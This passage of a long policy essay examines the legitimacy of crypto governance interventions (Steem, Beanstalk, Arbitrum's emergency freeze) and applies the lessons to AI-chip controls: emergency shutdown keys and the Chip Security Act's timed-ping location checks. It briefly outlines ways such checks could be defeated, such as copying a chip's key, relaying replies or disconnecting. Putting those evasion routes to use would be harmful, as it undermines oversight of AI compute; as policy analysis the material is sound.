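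The freedom also belongs mainly to people who understand it. Many holders leave their coins with an exchange, which chooses the software for them. Maxwell wrote that even among people who ran BIP-110 nodes, many said they hadn't known it could split the chain. People who leave by accident or stay through ignorance haven't consented to the rules they end up under.

So the freedom to fork does not generally amount to consent. It comes close for a well-informed user who has little at stake or many allies, but it is weak for a business whose customers are all on the main chain. It also restrains those with power. In 2017 a group of large Bitcoin companies agreed to double the block size through a hard fork. Critics called it a back-room deal and a corporate takeover, and some users seemed likely to continue on the original chain. The companies dropped the plan. The possibility of exit protected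 even users who would never have written any software, whether or not they had consented.

The owner of a controlled AI chip usually has neither the consent argument nor this protection. Forking works because a node runs whatever software its operator installs. A chip with locked firmware runs only what the manufacturer has signed, so if an owner copied the code and removed the licence check, the chip would not load the result. This would be true even if many owners agreed on better rules. Bitcoin's restarted chain faced a mild version of the same obstacle. Its users could change every rule in the software, but existing Bitcoin mining chips can perform only the old calculation, and new software cannot change that.

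Some owners do have alternatives. A university with modest needs might manage with older chips that have no controls, or rent computing from a provider under different rules. Either option would probably leave a company that trains the largest models unacceptably far behind its competitors.

Designers also have a reason to close off any remaining ways to opt out. When Ethereum Classic's users left, the rest of Ethereum could carry on under its own rules. A limit on dangerous training runs would fail if the developers who most wanted to exceed it could opt out, since the danger would reach everyone else. But the better such a control prevents opting out, the less chip owners' continued use of their chips can count as agreement. Whoever sets the limit would need some other basis for imposing it, such as a statute or a treaty.

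## Do token votes and emergency councils make an intervention legitimate?

Some blockchain projects have tried to establish the authority to impose decisions without a statute or treaty. Many hold token votes, in which voting power is proportional to holdings of a digital token. Some also elect a small council that can act immediately in an emergency. Even if a vote or the council's signatures meet all the software's requirements, the people affected may still see the decision as a seizure of power.

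### Two votes that passed

Steem, the social media blockchain that Justin Sun took over in 2020, relied on 21 "witnesses" to produce its blocks. Holders who locked up their coins elected 20 of the witnesses. Each holder could vote for up to 30 candidates, and every coin counted in full toward each candidate its holder chose, so if 51 million coins backed one list and 49 million backed another, the first list won all 20 seats. A rule change took effect once 17 witnesses had adopted it.

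Sun's purchase included about a fifth of all Steem coins, which the previous owners had promised to spend on developing the network and not to vote with. In February the witnesses, fearing that Sun would break the promise, adopted a soft fork that froze those coins. On 2 March three exchanges, Binance, Huobi and Poloniex, locked up about 42 million of their customers' coins to vote for Sun's candidates, who took all 20 seats and lifted the freeze. After customers protested, Binance and Huobi withdrew their votes. Binance's chief executive said the company had mistaken the vote for a routine upgrade. Later that month many users left for Hive, a copy of Steem. In May Steem's witnesses changed the rules again and took about 23.6 million coins from 64 accounts, many of which belonged to Sun's opponents.

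Beanstalk, a project that issued a digital currency meant to be worth one dollar, gave votes to people who deposited tokens with it. A proposal that had been public for a day could take effect immediately if it had two-thirds of the votes. On 16 April 2022 an attacker submitted a proposal to hand over the project's deposits. The next day the attacker borrowed about $1 billion through flash loans, which need no collateral because the borrower must repay them within the same transaction or the whole transaction is void. The attacker deposited the money, received more than two-thirds of the votes, passed the proposal, collected the deposits and repaid the loans. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, and the attacker kept roughly $76 million. When the project reopened in August, votes took place outside the blockchain and no longer took effect automatically. A group of keyholders had to carry out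 the results.

### What was wrong if every vote was valid?

People usually defend weighting votes by tokens by arguing that those with the most tokens have the most to lose from a bad decision. But the exchanges had little to lose in Steem, because the coins they voted with belonged to customers who had not asked them to vote. Beanstalk's attacker held a stake for only a few seconds.

Software can fix the second problem by counting only the tokens that each address held before the proposal appeared, so tokens borrowed afterward don't count. The first problem is harder because software can't determine whether 42 million coins at an exchange's address belong to the exchange or to its customers. Someone outside the system has to know who owns the coins and be able to hold the exchange to its duties.

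Even voters who own their tokens can abuse a majority. Suppose a holder with a share *s* of a project can pass any proposal alone, and the project's deposits are worth *V*. Taking everything brings in *V* but destroys a stake worth *sV*, so the holder gains

*V* − *sV* = (1 − *s*)*V*.

A borrower who will own nothing a moment later has *s* = 0 and gains the full amount. The owner of two-thirds of a $180 million project would still gain $60 million. Long-term ownership reduces the temptation but does not remove it, so the minority also needs a rule that prevents any majority from voting away its deposits.

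Anyone can recount a token vote from public records, and strangers in different countries can take part without a shared list of citizens. Giving each person one vote would require a trusted official to check identities, which token voting avoids. But people who use a network without owning its token have no say in it, however much they stand to lose.

### The Arbitrum freeze

The Arbitrum One network processes transactions cheaply and records the results on Ethereum. Holders of its token, ARB, govern it as the Arbitrum DAO. They elect a 12-member Security Council in two groups of six, with staggered 12-month terms. According to *Arbitrum Security Council Recommendations*, either the token holders or the other members can remove a member on specified grounds. In an emergency, any nine members can act without a token-holder vote, so four members can block an action by refusing to approve it.

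On 18 April 2026, attackers stole 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million, from KelpDAO. The rsETH token represents ether that users have deposited to earn a return. KelpDAO's system for moving the token between blockchains relied on a single verifier, which the attackers got to confirm a false message. They then used the stolen tokens as collateral to borrow about $236 million in ether from Aave and other lending services, according to *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026), an analysis by the London law firm Travers Smith. LayerZero, which supplied the messaging system, suspected Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group.

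The attackers moved some of the ether to an address on Arbitrum. Normally only someone with that address's private key can spend from it. The council found another way, which Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes:

1. The council replaced the code of the Inbox, the program on Ethereum through which messages enter Arbitrum, with a version that had one extra function.
2. That function sent a message that appeared to come from the attackers' address, and the message transferred 30,765.67 ether to a new address.
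3. The council restored the Inbox's original code.

All three steps took effect in a single transaction. Only a further action by Arbitrum's governance could move the ether from its new address. The event log recorded both code changes, but according to Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026), a standard query of the program's current code would not have revealed them. An inspector who relied on periodic attestation reports from an AI chip could miss a brief firmware change in the same way.

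The action took place at 11:26pm Eastern time on 20 April, according to index.vn (2026). Arbitrum's post gives the same time on 21 April, which must be a day late because The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) appeared at 12:26am on 21 April. The mistake may have arisen because it was already 21 April in London.

The main argument for such a council is speed. *Legitimate Overrides*, a study of how crypto projects respond to thefts, found that small groups of signers took a median of about 30 minutes to contain one. Security councils and similar bodies took about 90 minutes, and token votes took days. Arbitrum's council needed about two days, but the network's full voting procedure would have taken at least 35 days after an initial poll. Bankless lists the steps: a three-day delay, a vote of at least 14 days, an eight-day wait, about a week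 for the result to reach Ethereum and another three-day wait. Parameter reports that the attackers began trying to launder the rest of their money within hours of the freeze.

### Five claims on the same ether

Once the ether was frozen, the power to move it and the right to have it belonged to different people.

| Claimant | Basis of the claim | Power over the ether |
|---|---|---|
| Holder of the original address | The private key | Complete until 20 April, none afterwards |
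| Security Council | Election and the emergency clause in Arbitrum's constitution | Can move it with nine signatures |
| ARB holders | A token vote | Can move it after at least 35 days |
| North Korea's creditors | Judgments of US courts | Cannot move it, but can ask a court to punish anyone who does |
| Victims of the theft | Ownership before the theft | None |

The keyholder's claim is the weakest, although it would rank first under the slogan "not your keys, not your coins". Hardly anyone on Arbitrum's forum defended that claim.

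On 25 April Aave Labs, KelpDAO and three other companies proposed giving the ether to DeFi United, a fund that the industry had set up to repay victims. Token holders then voted on the proposal in a non-binding poll from 30 April to 7 May. The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026) reports that 182.2 million votes, or 90.96% of the total, were in favour and about 9% were abstentions, which left almost none against. About 200 million votes were cast, out of roughly 10 billion ARB in existence, so the votes in favour represented less than 2% of the tokens.

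On 1 May, while the poll was open, a fourth group became involved when lawyers served Arbitrum DAO with a restraining notice on behalf of families who had won three US judgments against North Korea. One of the lawyers, Charles Gerstein, in *[Constitutional] AIP*, posted the notice on the forum thread where delegates (people who vote with their own tokens and those other holders assign to them) were discussing the release. The judgments were for $330 million, about $169 million and $378 million, a total of more than $877 million before interest. DL News reports that the $330 million judgment went to relatives of a South Korean minister of religion whom North Korean agents abducted in 2000 and presumably killed.

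The notice forbade Arbitrum DAO, under threat of contempt of court, to transfer any property in which North Korea had an interest. The lawyers argued that the ether was North Korean property because Lazarus had stolen it on North Korea's behalf, and that US law lets victims of terrorism collect what a state owes them from such property. Unchained points out that the freeze had made this claim possible, because a court could give orders to Arbitrum's governance but not to an unknown person with a private key.

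Aave's US company asked the court on 4 May to lift the notice. It argued that nobody had proved Lazarus was responsible, and that "a thief does not own what he steals" (as quoted in The Block's *Aave fights court-ordered $73 million ETH freeze*, 2026). A delegate on the forum made the same point and added that paying the families with this ether would make one group of victims cover North Korea's debt to another.

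That reply is strong if the ether was simply stolen. But the attackers borrowed much of their ether against unbacked tokens, which is closer to fraud. Courts often treat theft and fraud differently. A thief gets no title to the property, but someone who obtains it by deception may hold title until the victim cancels it. If the frozen ether came from those loans, the rule about thieves might not decide the case.

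Delegates also disagreed somewhat about which victims should benefit. The ether was meant to help restore the backing of rsETH, which would benefit its holders and the people who had lent ether through Aave. Some delegates discussed whether Arbitrum's users should come first. Others replied that the money had never belonged to Arbitrum's treasury, so Arbitrum's users had no special claim to it.

On 8 May the court allowed a vote to transfer the ether to Aave's company, on condition that the restraint moved with it. Under the order, voting would not break the notice. The Defiant describes the order as procedural because it left ownership undecided. Aave Labs' *[Constitutional] AIP* (2026) amended the proposal to match. The ether would originally have gone to an account that needed three of four signatures, from Aave, KelpDAO and two other organisations. Under the amended proposal, it would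 go to a wallet under Aave's sole control, which the company promised not to spend from until the court allowed it.

The latest reports of the case date from mid-May. The Cryptonomist's *Aave frozen ETH dispute* (2026) reported on 14 May that Judge Margaret Garnett had declined to free the ether for now, had asked for further arguments by 22 May and expected to return to the matter around 5 June. It also reported that Aave already had the ether. That cannot be right, because the binding vote was not due to open until 15 May, according to Evans's *Aave and Arbitrum Launch Binding On-Chain Vote*. Even if the vote passed, the waiting periods would have kept the ether where it was until about mid-June.

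### What the delegates wanted

Most people who commented on the freeze approved of it, but several of them were also worried. One wrote that the action was right but asked, "What stops this power from being used again under less clear circumstances?" The commenter wanted a published policy on what justifies bypassing a vote, who may request an emergency action and what the council must report afterwards. Another asked whether the authorities had to request a freeze first. The council had acted "with input from law enforcement as to the exploiter's identity", according to the statement The Block quoted, but Arbitrum did not explain what that input was.

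Robby Greenfield, who also commented under Arbitrum's post, called the freeze "the right call" but observed that a function able to impersonate any address is a general power, even if the council used it only once and then removed it. Another commenter praised the council for having authority "within a narrow scope". That describes how the council used its power, but nine members who can replace the network's core programs can do almost anything to it. They are limited by the constitution and their own restraint.

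In *Security Council Emergency Action*, Oliver argued that Arbitrum has layers of authority, with broad participation most of the time and concentrated power in a crisis, and that it should define them openly before the next crisis. Oliver thought the old dispute over whether Arbitrum is decentralised was misguided. Oliver conceded that a clear description of who controls what also helps regulators and litigants find someone to hold responsible.

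The legal threat changed how people voted. One delegate abstained in the first poll because of the risk, and others would support the proposal in the binding vote only if Arbitrum promised to cover their legal costs. The governance team of L2BEAT, which rates networks like Arbitrum, voted for the amended proposal and denied in *[Constitutional] AIP* that the court had forced the DAO's decision. The court did not order a transfer, but it had forbidden the use that delegates had just approved for the ether, and it then allowed a transfer on its own conditions.

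Delegates could check the technical details of the transfer, but they had no comparable way to determine who owned the 30,765 ether being moved. One delegate noticed that the transaction would send 0.05 ether less than the proposal stated, a difference of about $100 out of roughly $65 million. The missing amount turned out to cover the transaction fee.

### Authority before, approval after

A claim that the freeze was legitimate could rest on authority given in advance, on approval given afterwards or on its good result.

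The council had some authority before it intervened. Patrick McCorry of the Arbitrum Foundation, which supports the network, told Parameter that anyone could see the council's powers and that its members were "elected by token holders, not hand-picked by us". About two years earlier, token holders had also passed Arbitrum DAO's *Constitutional AIP*, which changed the council's structure to meet L2BEAT's requirements, so they had considered the institution and kept it. The council therefore has a much better claim to legitimacy than a company that appoints itself. That claim is weaker for people who kept ether on Arbitrum without owning ARB, since they had no vote. As Travers Smith notes, users may not have known that anyone could move funds without their keys.

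It is less clear whether the authority covered this case. Arbitrum's 2023 constitution reserves emergency actions for true security emergencies, and gives the example of a critical vulnerability that could seriously compromise the network. The theft involved no flaw in Arbitrum. Defenders of the freeze can argue that this is only an example, and that a $292 million theft which left Aave with large bad debts threatened everyone who used the network, but critics can respond that this reading makes any large crime on Arbitrum an emergency. The council's next intervention raised no such doubt, because the *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) post for 24 May describes a repair to a flaw in the network's own governance software.

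A court could have supplied the authority instead. According to Travers Smith, after a $320 million theft in 2022, an affiliate of the trading firm Jump Crypto obtained an English High Court order directing the company behind a service called Oasis to recover stolen assets. The company used a known weakness in the service's software to do this without the holder's key. The technical step resembled Arbitrum's, but a judge had approved it first. The order came the year after the theft, so the recovery was possible only because the assets were still there.

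Delegates were voting on what to do with ether that the council had already taken, so the 90.96% doesn't measure approval of the freeze. Neither of the two votes offered a way to condemn the council's action. Someone who thought the council had exceeded its powers could still want victims repaid, and voting no would not have undone the freeze. Aave Labs explained in its amended proposal that a vote against would leave the ether where it was.

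Approval after the fact carries more weight when people can refuse it. In 2023 the Arbitrum Foundation asked token holders to approve a package that included 750 million ARB for its own budget. It then said the vote was to ratify decisions it had already made, and it had begun to use the tokens. Most of the votes went against the package, and the foundation had to split it up and accept closer reporting on its spending. Ethereum users who rejected the rescue after The DAO could refuse in a different way, by staying on the old chain. Arbitrum's users didn't have that option because there was no unfrozen version of their network.

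Taking money from thieves and keeping it for their victims was plainly better than letting them launder it, but that does not show that the council had the authority to do it. A lone hacker who broke into Arbitrum and did the same would have achieved as much without any authority. And if the council had followed the same procedure on the same evidence but traced the ether to an innocent person, the result would have been an injustice, though the council's authority would have been no less. Travers Smith warns of such mistakes if councils begin to intervene more often. A good result is a reason to be glad that someone acted, and perhaps to forgive them if they exceeded their powers.

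On balance, the council was entitled to exist, and its claim to act in this case was defensible but stretched. The later vote did not settle that claim, because it was on a different question.

### The second freeze

The council used the same method on 30 October, according to Basis Desk. After thieves took $6.3 billion from Binance, the council moved 8,425 ether and 74.56 million ARB out of an address connected with them. This also cancelled any transfers from the address that the thieves had signed in advance. A token vote was again to decide what happened to the assets.

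The ARB in that address gave its holder voting power as well as money. It equalled about two-fifths of the votes that had carried the poll in May, so a thief who assigned the tokens to a delegate could have become one of the largest voters on what to do with stolen funds. The council prevented that by removing a large block of votes from the electorate that chooses the council's members. Few people would object in this case, but the same technique would work on the tokens of a legitimate holder who opposed the council.

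Basis Desk's *ADGM Sets 6-Week Asset Handover in $6.3B Binance Hack* (2026) reports that on 1 December a judge in Abu Dhabi approved a six-week deadline for those holding the stolen funds to hand them over, and names the Arbitrum Foundation among the parties affected. If the deadline applies to the assets on Arbitrum, the token holders have 42 days for a procedure whose binding steps take at least 35. That leaves at most a week to draft a proposal, discuss it and hold the first poll. The council could move the assets sooner, but it would be using an emergency power to avoid the vote it had promised.

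### An emergency key for AI

The licensed AI chip described earlier stops when two of three bodies withhold their signatures, which could take up to three months. A regulator facing a dangerous training run might want a faster method, such as a key that stops a chip at once. That key would resemble the power of Arbitrum's council, and its holders would need written answers to the questions that delegates asked after the freeze. jemhs, who uses the KelpDAO case to test ways of limiting emergency powers, lists choices such as enumerated powers, standards of evidence and expiry dates. Applied to a shutdown key, they might look like this:

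| Limit | A possible rule | What the chip can check |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The order applies only to named chips used in one training run | Whether the order names this chip |
| Trigger | The keyholders have written evidence of serious and imminent danger | Only that enough keyholders signed |
| Review | A court confirms the order within 72 hours | Whether the court's signature arrived in time |
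| Removal | The legislature can replace a keyholder | Whether the key is on the current list |

Engineers can build many of these safeguards into the chip. An order that expires automatically protects the chip's owner even if the keyholders don't want to revisit it, and a public log makes it harder for them to issue orders secretly. The trigger is the hardest part to build in, because the chip cannot verify that the danger is real.

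Keyholders can also sign by mistake or under a false impression. On 1 April 2026, less than three weeks before the KelpDAO theft, attackers took about $285 million from Drift, a cryptocurrency exchange with its own security council. Travers Smith describes how they posed as a trading firm, met Drift's contributors at conferences and deposited more than $1 million to win trust. They obtained transactions that the council had signed in advance, with valid signatures, and used them to take administrative control and drain about half of the exchange's deposits in twelve minutes. A delay between signing and taking effect would have given someone time to notice, but emergency keys are meant to avoid such delays.

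Designers also have to decide what happens if nobody acts after the emergency. Under a test published by Just Security, far-reaching emergency measures need a genuine emergency, broad consensus, protection for vulnerable groups and time limits. Arbitrum's freeze had no time limit, so the ether would stay frozen unless Arbitrum's governance acted again, and the people who wanted it back had to organise a vote. The delay did little harm to the ether itself, but Aave's users kept paying interest on their loans. If an emergency order shut down a data centre, a hospital that relied on a diagnostic model there could not wait 35 days. If the order expired after 72 hours, the keyholders would have to convince a court within that time, or a dangerous training run would restart.

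## What would location checks on exported AI chips settle?

In late 2026 the US Congress was considering the Chip Security Act, a milder control on AI chips than an emergency shutdown key. The act would require some way of checking that nobody has diverted exported AI chips to China or another restricted country. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers keep evading the rules. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

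One method is to time how long a chip takes to answer a message, which can give strong evidence of where the chip is. Most of these chips would belong to foreign companies and be located abroad, so the bill also raises the question of what entitles the US government to ask where they are.

### How a reply limits distance

Suppose an American company has sold a chip to a data centre in Malaysia and wants to confirm that the chip is still there. A trusted "landmark" server in Kuala Lumpur sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns the signature. The server records how long the reply took, then checks that the signature is valid.

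No message can travel faster than light, which covers 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km in optical fibre, according to *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*. The message has to go there and back. If the exchange takes *t* milliseconds and the signal travels at speed *v*, the chip's distance *d* from the server satisfies

*d* ≤ *vt* / 2.

For a reply after 10 milliseconds, this gives 200 × 10 / 2 = 1,000 km if the signal went through fibre all the way. Radio links are faster than fibre, so a cautious regulator would use the speed of light in a vacuum, which gives 1,500 km. The Chinese island of Hainan is more than 1,800 km from Kuala Lumpur and the mainland is further, so the chip cannot be in either place. For a reply after 15 milliseconds, the two speeds give 1,500 km and 2,250 km, so whether the chip could be in Hainan depends on what the regulator assumes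 about the cables.

The chip's owner can slow the reply but cannot speed it up. A smuggler might leave a computer in Kuala Lumpur to pass the question on to a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, but the round trip between them would take nearly 17 milliseconds even at the speed of light in a vacuum. The trick would work only if the smuggler had copied the chip's private key, so that the computer in Kuala Lumpur could sign the reply itself. The regulator also has to trust whoever runs the server to report its position and the times correctly.

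Satellite positioning would be simpler, but AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* notes that satellite signals often cannot get through data centre walls, and that attackers can fake them.

Supporters of the bill put the accuracy of timed checks at about 50 miles (80 km). A single server could guarantee that a chip was within that distance only if the whole exchange, including the time the chip needs to sign its reply, took about half a millisecond or less. The figure is more plausible as an estimate based on several servers and typical network speeds, but an owner could make that estimate less accurate by delaying replies. An owner can also disconnect the chip. The server then gets no reply, which could mean smuggling, a fault, a chip in storage or a secure site with no internet connection.

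### Location, user and use

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, separates three things a regulator may want to verify: where a chip is, who has it or can access it, and what they use it for. The reply from Kuala Lumpur bears only on the first, because it would arrive just as quickly whether the data centre had rented the chip to a hospital, a university or a Chinese military contractor.

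Critics of the bill, including the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, point out that a chip in Singapore could be part of a cloud service run by Google or Microsoft, or a Chinese shell company could be using it to train an AI model. Chips can also serve Chinese companies while staying where the exporter said they would be. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that American chips and cloud services are helping Chinese models spread.

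Location checks would detect some smuggling routes more easily than others. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, traced restricted Nvidia chips to China through Southeast Asian transshipment and purchases by universities, and examined the corporate ownership behind a $4.6 billion chip importer. Timed replies could expose a chip that had moved from Malaysia to China, but investigators would still need company records to find out who owned the importer. The original 2025 bill, as published by the House Select Committee on China, would have required licence holders to report credible information that a chip had gone to a different place or user, though location checks would not have identified the user.

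The reply also does not show whether the export rule is good. The server would make the same measurement if the United States banned sales to France.

### What the act would require

Representative Bill Huizenga and Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compares its deadlines with those of the original bill, counting from the day the act becomes law:

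| Step | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a basic security mechanism | 180 days | 1 year |
| Rules for reporting diversion and tampering | 180 days | 1 year |
| Commerce Department assesses stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years |
| Commerce Department requires the stronger mechanisms it finds appropriate | Compulsory | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment |

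Stronger mechanisms might therefore not arrive until about four years after the act passed. Rehman also criticises the provision for "periodic" inspections, because an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence. Inspections are only one of about four methods the Commerce Department could choose.

In June Huizenga offered a longer text for the annual defence bill. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) covers advanced chips, and computers containing them, that fall under named export-control categories. It applies only to products that companies design or market for data centres. It excludes ordinary processors, network switches and every chip inside the United States. It permits four kinds of check:

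- audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- attestations by a US-based company, or another that the Commerce Department considers reliable, that it can account for all its chips
- timed "pings" from a landmark server
- any other method that the department decides can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

An attestation here is a company's statement about its stock, and need not involve the signed reports that chips can generate about their own software. The department would have 210 days to report to Congress on the options, 270 days to propose regulations and a year to finalize them.

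The amendment leaves many important choices to the Secretary of Commerce, who could set different requirements for different regions and companies. Countries under a US arms embargo would automatically count as "destinations of concern", and the Secretary could add any other country. The Secretary could also keep a record of the location and current user of every exported chip.

Two changes from the March text add to this discretion. The March text required the final regulations to include a duty to report when a check failed to confirm that a chip was still in an allowed place, but under the June text they "may include" one. The March text also required reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable", while the June text required it only as far as it was consistent with the Secretary's own recommendations. A Secretary who disliked the policy could therefore comply with the June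 version while requiring little of exporters.

In July the Senate's leaders were preparing to add the act and two other chip bills to their own defence bill, according to *Tech* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Jim Banks. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of chip bills for the first time, while lawmakers were still trying to get them into the year-end package, according to a report relayed in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

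### Would the checks catch smugglers?

The sponsors' first argument is about military risk. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, says in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that if America exports these chips, it needs confidence that the Chinese military will not get them. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, adds that location checks would make American chips harder to steal.

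The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies including Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", as quoted in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The same article reports that Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the act, told MIT Technology Review in November that the private reaction of Nvidia's technical staff was "yeah, of course we can do this."

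Foster has an interest in the bill's success, and Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. But other evidence also suggests that location checks are feasible. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country a chip is in. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, published by the campaign arm of an AI research group in San Francisco, quotes Nvidia calling software location checks "technically feasible to develop" and reports working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 chips. This largely answers the objection that the checks are "infeasible", but not that they are "untested", because a prototype on a few chips does not show how well a worldwide system would withstand smugglers trying to defeat it.

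The most careful assessment is *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET judges methods by how verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable they are, and prefers a central system of timed pings, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. Pings become cheaper than inspections as the number of chips grows, and they are more robust than video inspections or asking owners to post chips back for examination.

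CSET concludes that the system would have a "feasible but non-trivial cost". An earlier proposal, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, estimated that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, but that would not pay for a worldwide inspection force. CSET expects the system to give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs. It also warns that the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

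A failed location check is useful only if somebody follows it up. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether controls built into chips can replace enforcement by institutions, and CSET's design suggests that they cannot. If 40 chips in Malaysia stop replying, someone has to visit the data centre, and an American official would need Malaysia's permission to do so. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that the necessary international cooperation does not exist. That is not a strong enough reason to abandon the idea, since even a partial list of missing chips would help investigators, but the checks will work best where foreign governments choose to help.

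CSET also proposes taking some of the work away from the companies. One body would be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several changes of owner. A certified third party would run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest, since an exporter that loses a customer whenever it reports a missing chip has a reason not to look closely.

### Backdoors and kill switches

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warned that the security mechanism required by the 2025 version of the bill could give attackers a way in. Companies sell the same chips to American hospitals and government departments, so a flaw in the tracking software could reveal where those chips are or let an attacker disable them. The Senate version also required officials to study ways of modifying illegally acquired chips, which the group saw as a step towards a remote "kill switch".

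Better engineering can reduce these risks. A small program that can only sign a number doesn't need to read or interrupt the chip's work. The June text says that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require hardware changes for location checks. Secure sites with no internet connection could use inspections. The Center for AI Safety argues that the comparison with the Clipper chip fails because location software would not give anyone access to what a chip computes. That is correct for a program built as the Center describes.

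Its claim that the act "explicitly forbids" kill switches overstates the text. The June version says that nothing in it may be construed to *direct* the Secretary to require a mechanism that hinders a chip, such as a kill switch. The plain meaning is that the act does not order a kill switch, and another clause preserves whatever other enforcement powers the Secretary has. A court might still read the provision as a ban. Congress could remove the doubt by adding one sentence that forbids the Secretary to require a kill switch.

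The same group also assures readers that location data would stay with companies unless they had a problem to report. It was describing an earlier text, and the power to keep a government record of every exported chip lets the Secretary decide whether the data stays with companies. Rehman wants the record to be compulsory because it could help verify a future treaty.

### Beijing's summons to Nvidia

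On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip the company had designed for China to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor that would let someone control them remotely. The Center for AI Safety also quotes the company as saying that there were no kill switches or spyware.

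Nvidia also distinguished hardware backdoors from "software features, controlled by the user". By that distinction, Fleet Intelligence is acceptable because customers use it to monitor their own chips. The same measurement could help a customer find a missing server or help a US official check whether the customer has broken the law. The code might be identical in both cases, but the two uses differ in who can demand the result and what happens to an owner who refuses. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, which supports the act, argues that the existing technology lacks only a requirement to use it. For a foreign owner, that requirement would turn a convenient tool into a means of supervision by another country.

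Beijing made a broader complaint in 2026, when it responded to the plan to put the three chip bills into the defence act (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). An independent laboratory could perhaps have settled whether the H20 had a backdoor, but no test result would persuade China to accept American limits on its chip purchases.

China buys enough chips that it can refuse them as well as complain about them. Crawford (2026), in *Where Are the Chips Now?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting to go to mainland China. Beijing had let some in but had not approved large-scale imports. Few other countries could turn away that many chips and still hope to build advanced AI.

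### What a buyer could check

A data centre in Malaysia or Brazil doesn't have to take either Washington's word or Beijing's. With some skilled engineers, it could run its own tests:

| Claim | A test the buyer could run | What the test could miss |
|---|---|---|
| The chip sends only a signed reply | Record all traffic that leaves the data centre | Information hidden inside an encrypted message |
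| Nobody can switch the chip off remotely | Block its connection, then send it unexpected commands | A secret command that nobody tried |
| The location program matches its published code | Compile the code and compare fingerprints | Unpublished firmware that runs beneath the program |
| Updates add no new powers | Try each update on a few chips first | A function that starts working months later |

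These tests can reveal a backdoor but cannot prove that a chip has none. Published firmware and outside audits would help here too, and a group of countries could share the cost of one laboratory.

The tests also apply only to the current product. A later US law could require the next update to do more, and that requirement might be secret, as Britain's notice to Apple was.

*US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025) describes a Reuters report that US officials also tracked chips without telling buyers, by hiding devices in selected shipments of Dell and Super Micro servers. The devices were reportedly mostly in the packaging but sometimes in the servers, and were meant to help build cases against suspected smugglers. That may be ordinary police work under US law, but the buyers did not agree to it. Defenders of an openly stated location check can at least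 claim that the buyer knew about it and bought the chip anyway.

### May the seller set the terms?

That claim is the best American answer to foreign objections. Nobody has to buy an American chip, and sellers routinely set conditions. If Washington may block a chip's export, it seems entitled to allow the export on condition that the buyer shows where the chip is. Buyers may also gain. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* argues that confidence about where chips end up would let the United States sell them more widely. Without such checks, the obvious way to stop smuggling is to cut off whole regions, including honest buyers.

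A right to refuse does not justify every condition. A landlord may turn down a tenant, but may not make voting for a particular party a condition of the lease. A condition should serve the purpose that would have justified refusing and be no broader than that purpose requires. A location check does well by this standard, since the purpose is to keep chips out of certain countries. Demanding copies of every model the buyer trains would go much too far, even though it might reveal some military uses.

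It also matters who agreed to the condition. Nvidia's first customer signs a contract, but the June text also covers chips that change hands within a foreign country, and the Commerce Department could require stronger mechanisms at that point. A Malaysian company that buys used chips from another Malaysian company may never have dealt with an American seller. A seller's terms don't normally bind later owners. In 2017 the US Supreme Court held that Lexmark, a printer maker, could not use its patents to control what happened to cartridges it had sold, although it could still enforce its contracts with the original buyers. Export controls stay with a chip under US law, so their authority over the second owner has to come from that law, which is what the foreign objection disputed.

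Even the first customer's agreement is weak evidence of consent while so few companies make advanced AI chips. The Center for AI Safety accepts that China cannot yet meet world demand, though the Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that unhappy buyers may turn to Chinese suppliers. If buyers could switch easily, choosing an American chip would be much better evidence that they accepted the terms, but the checks would cover fewer of the world's chips.

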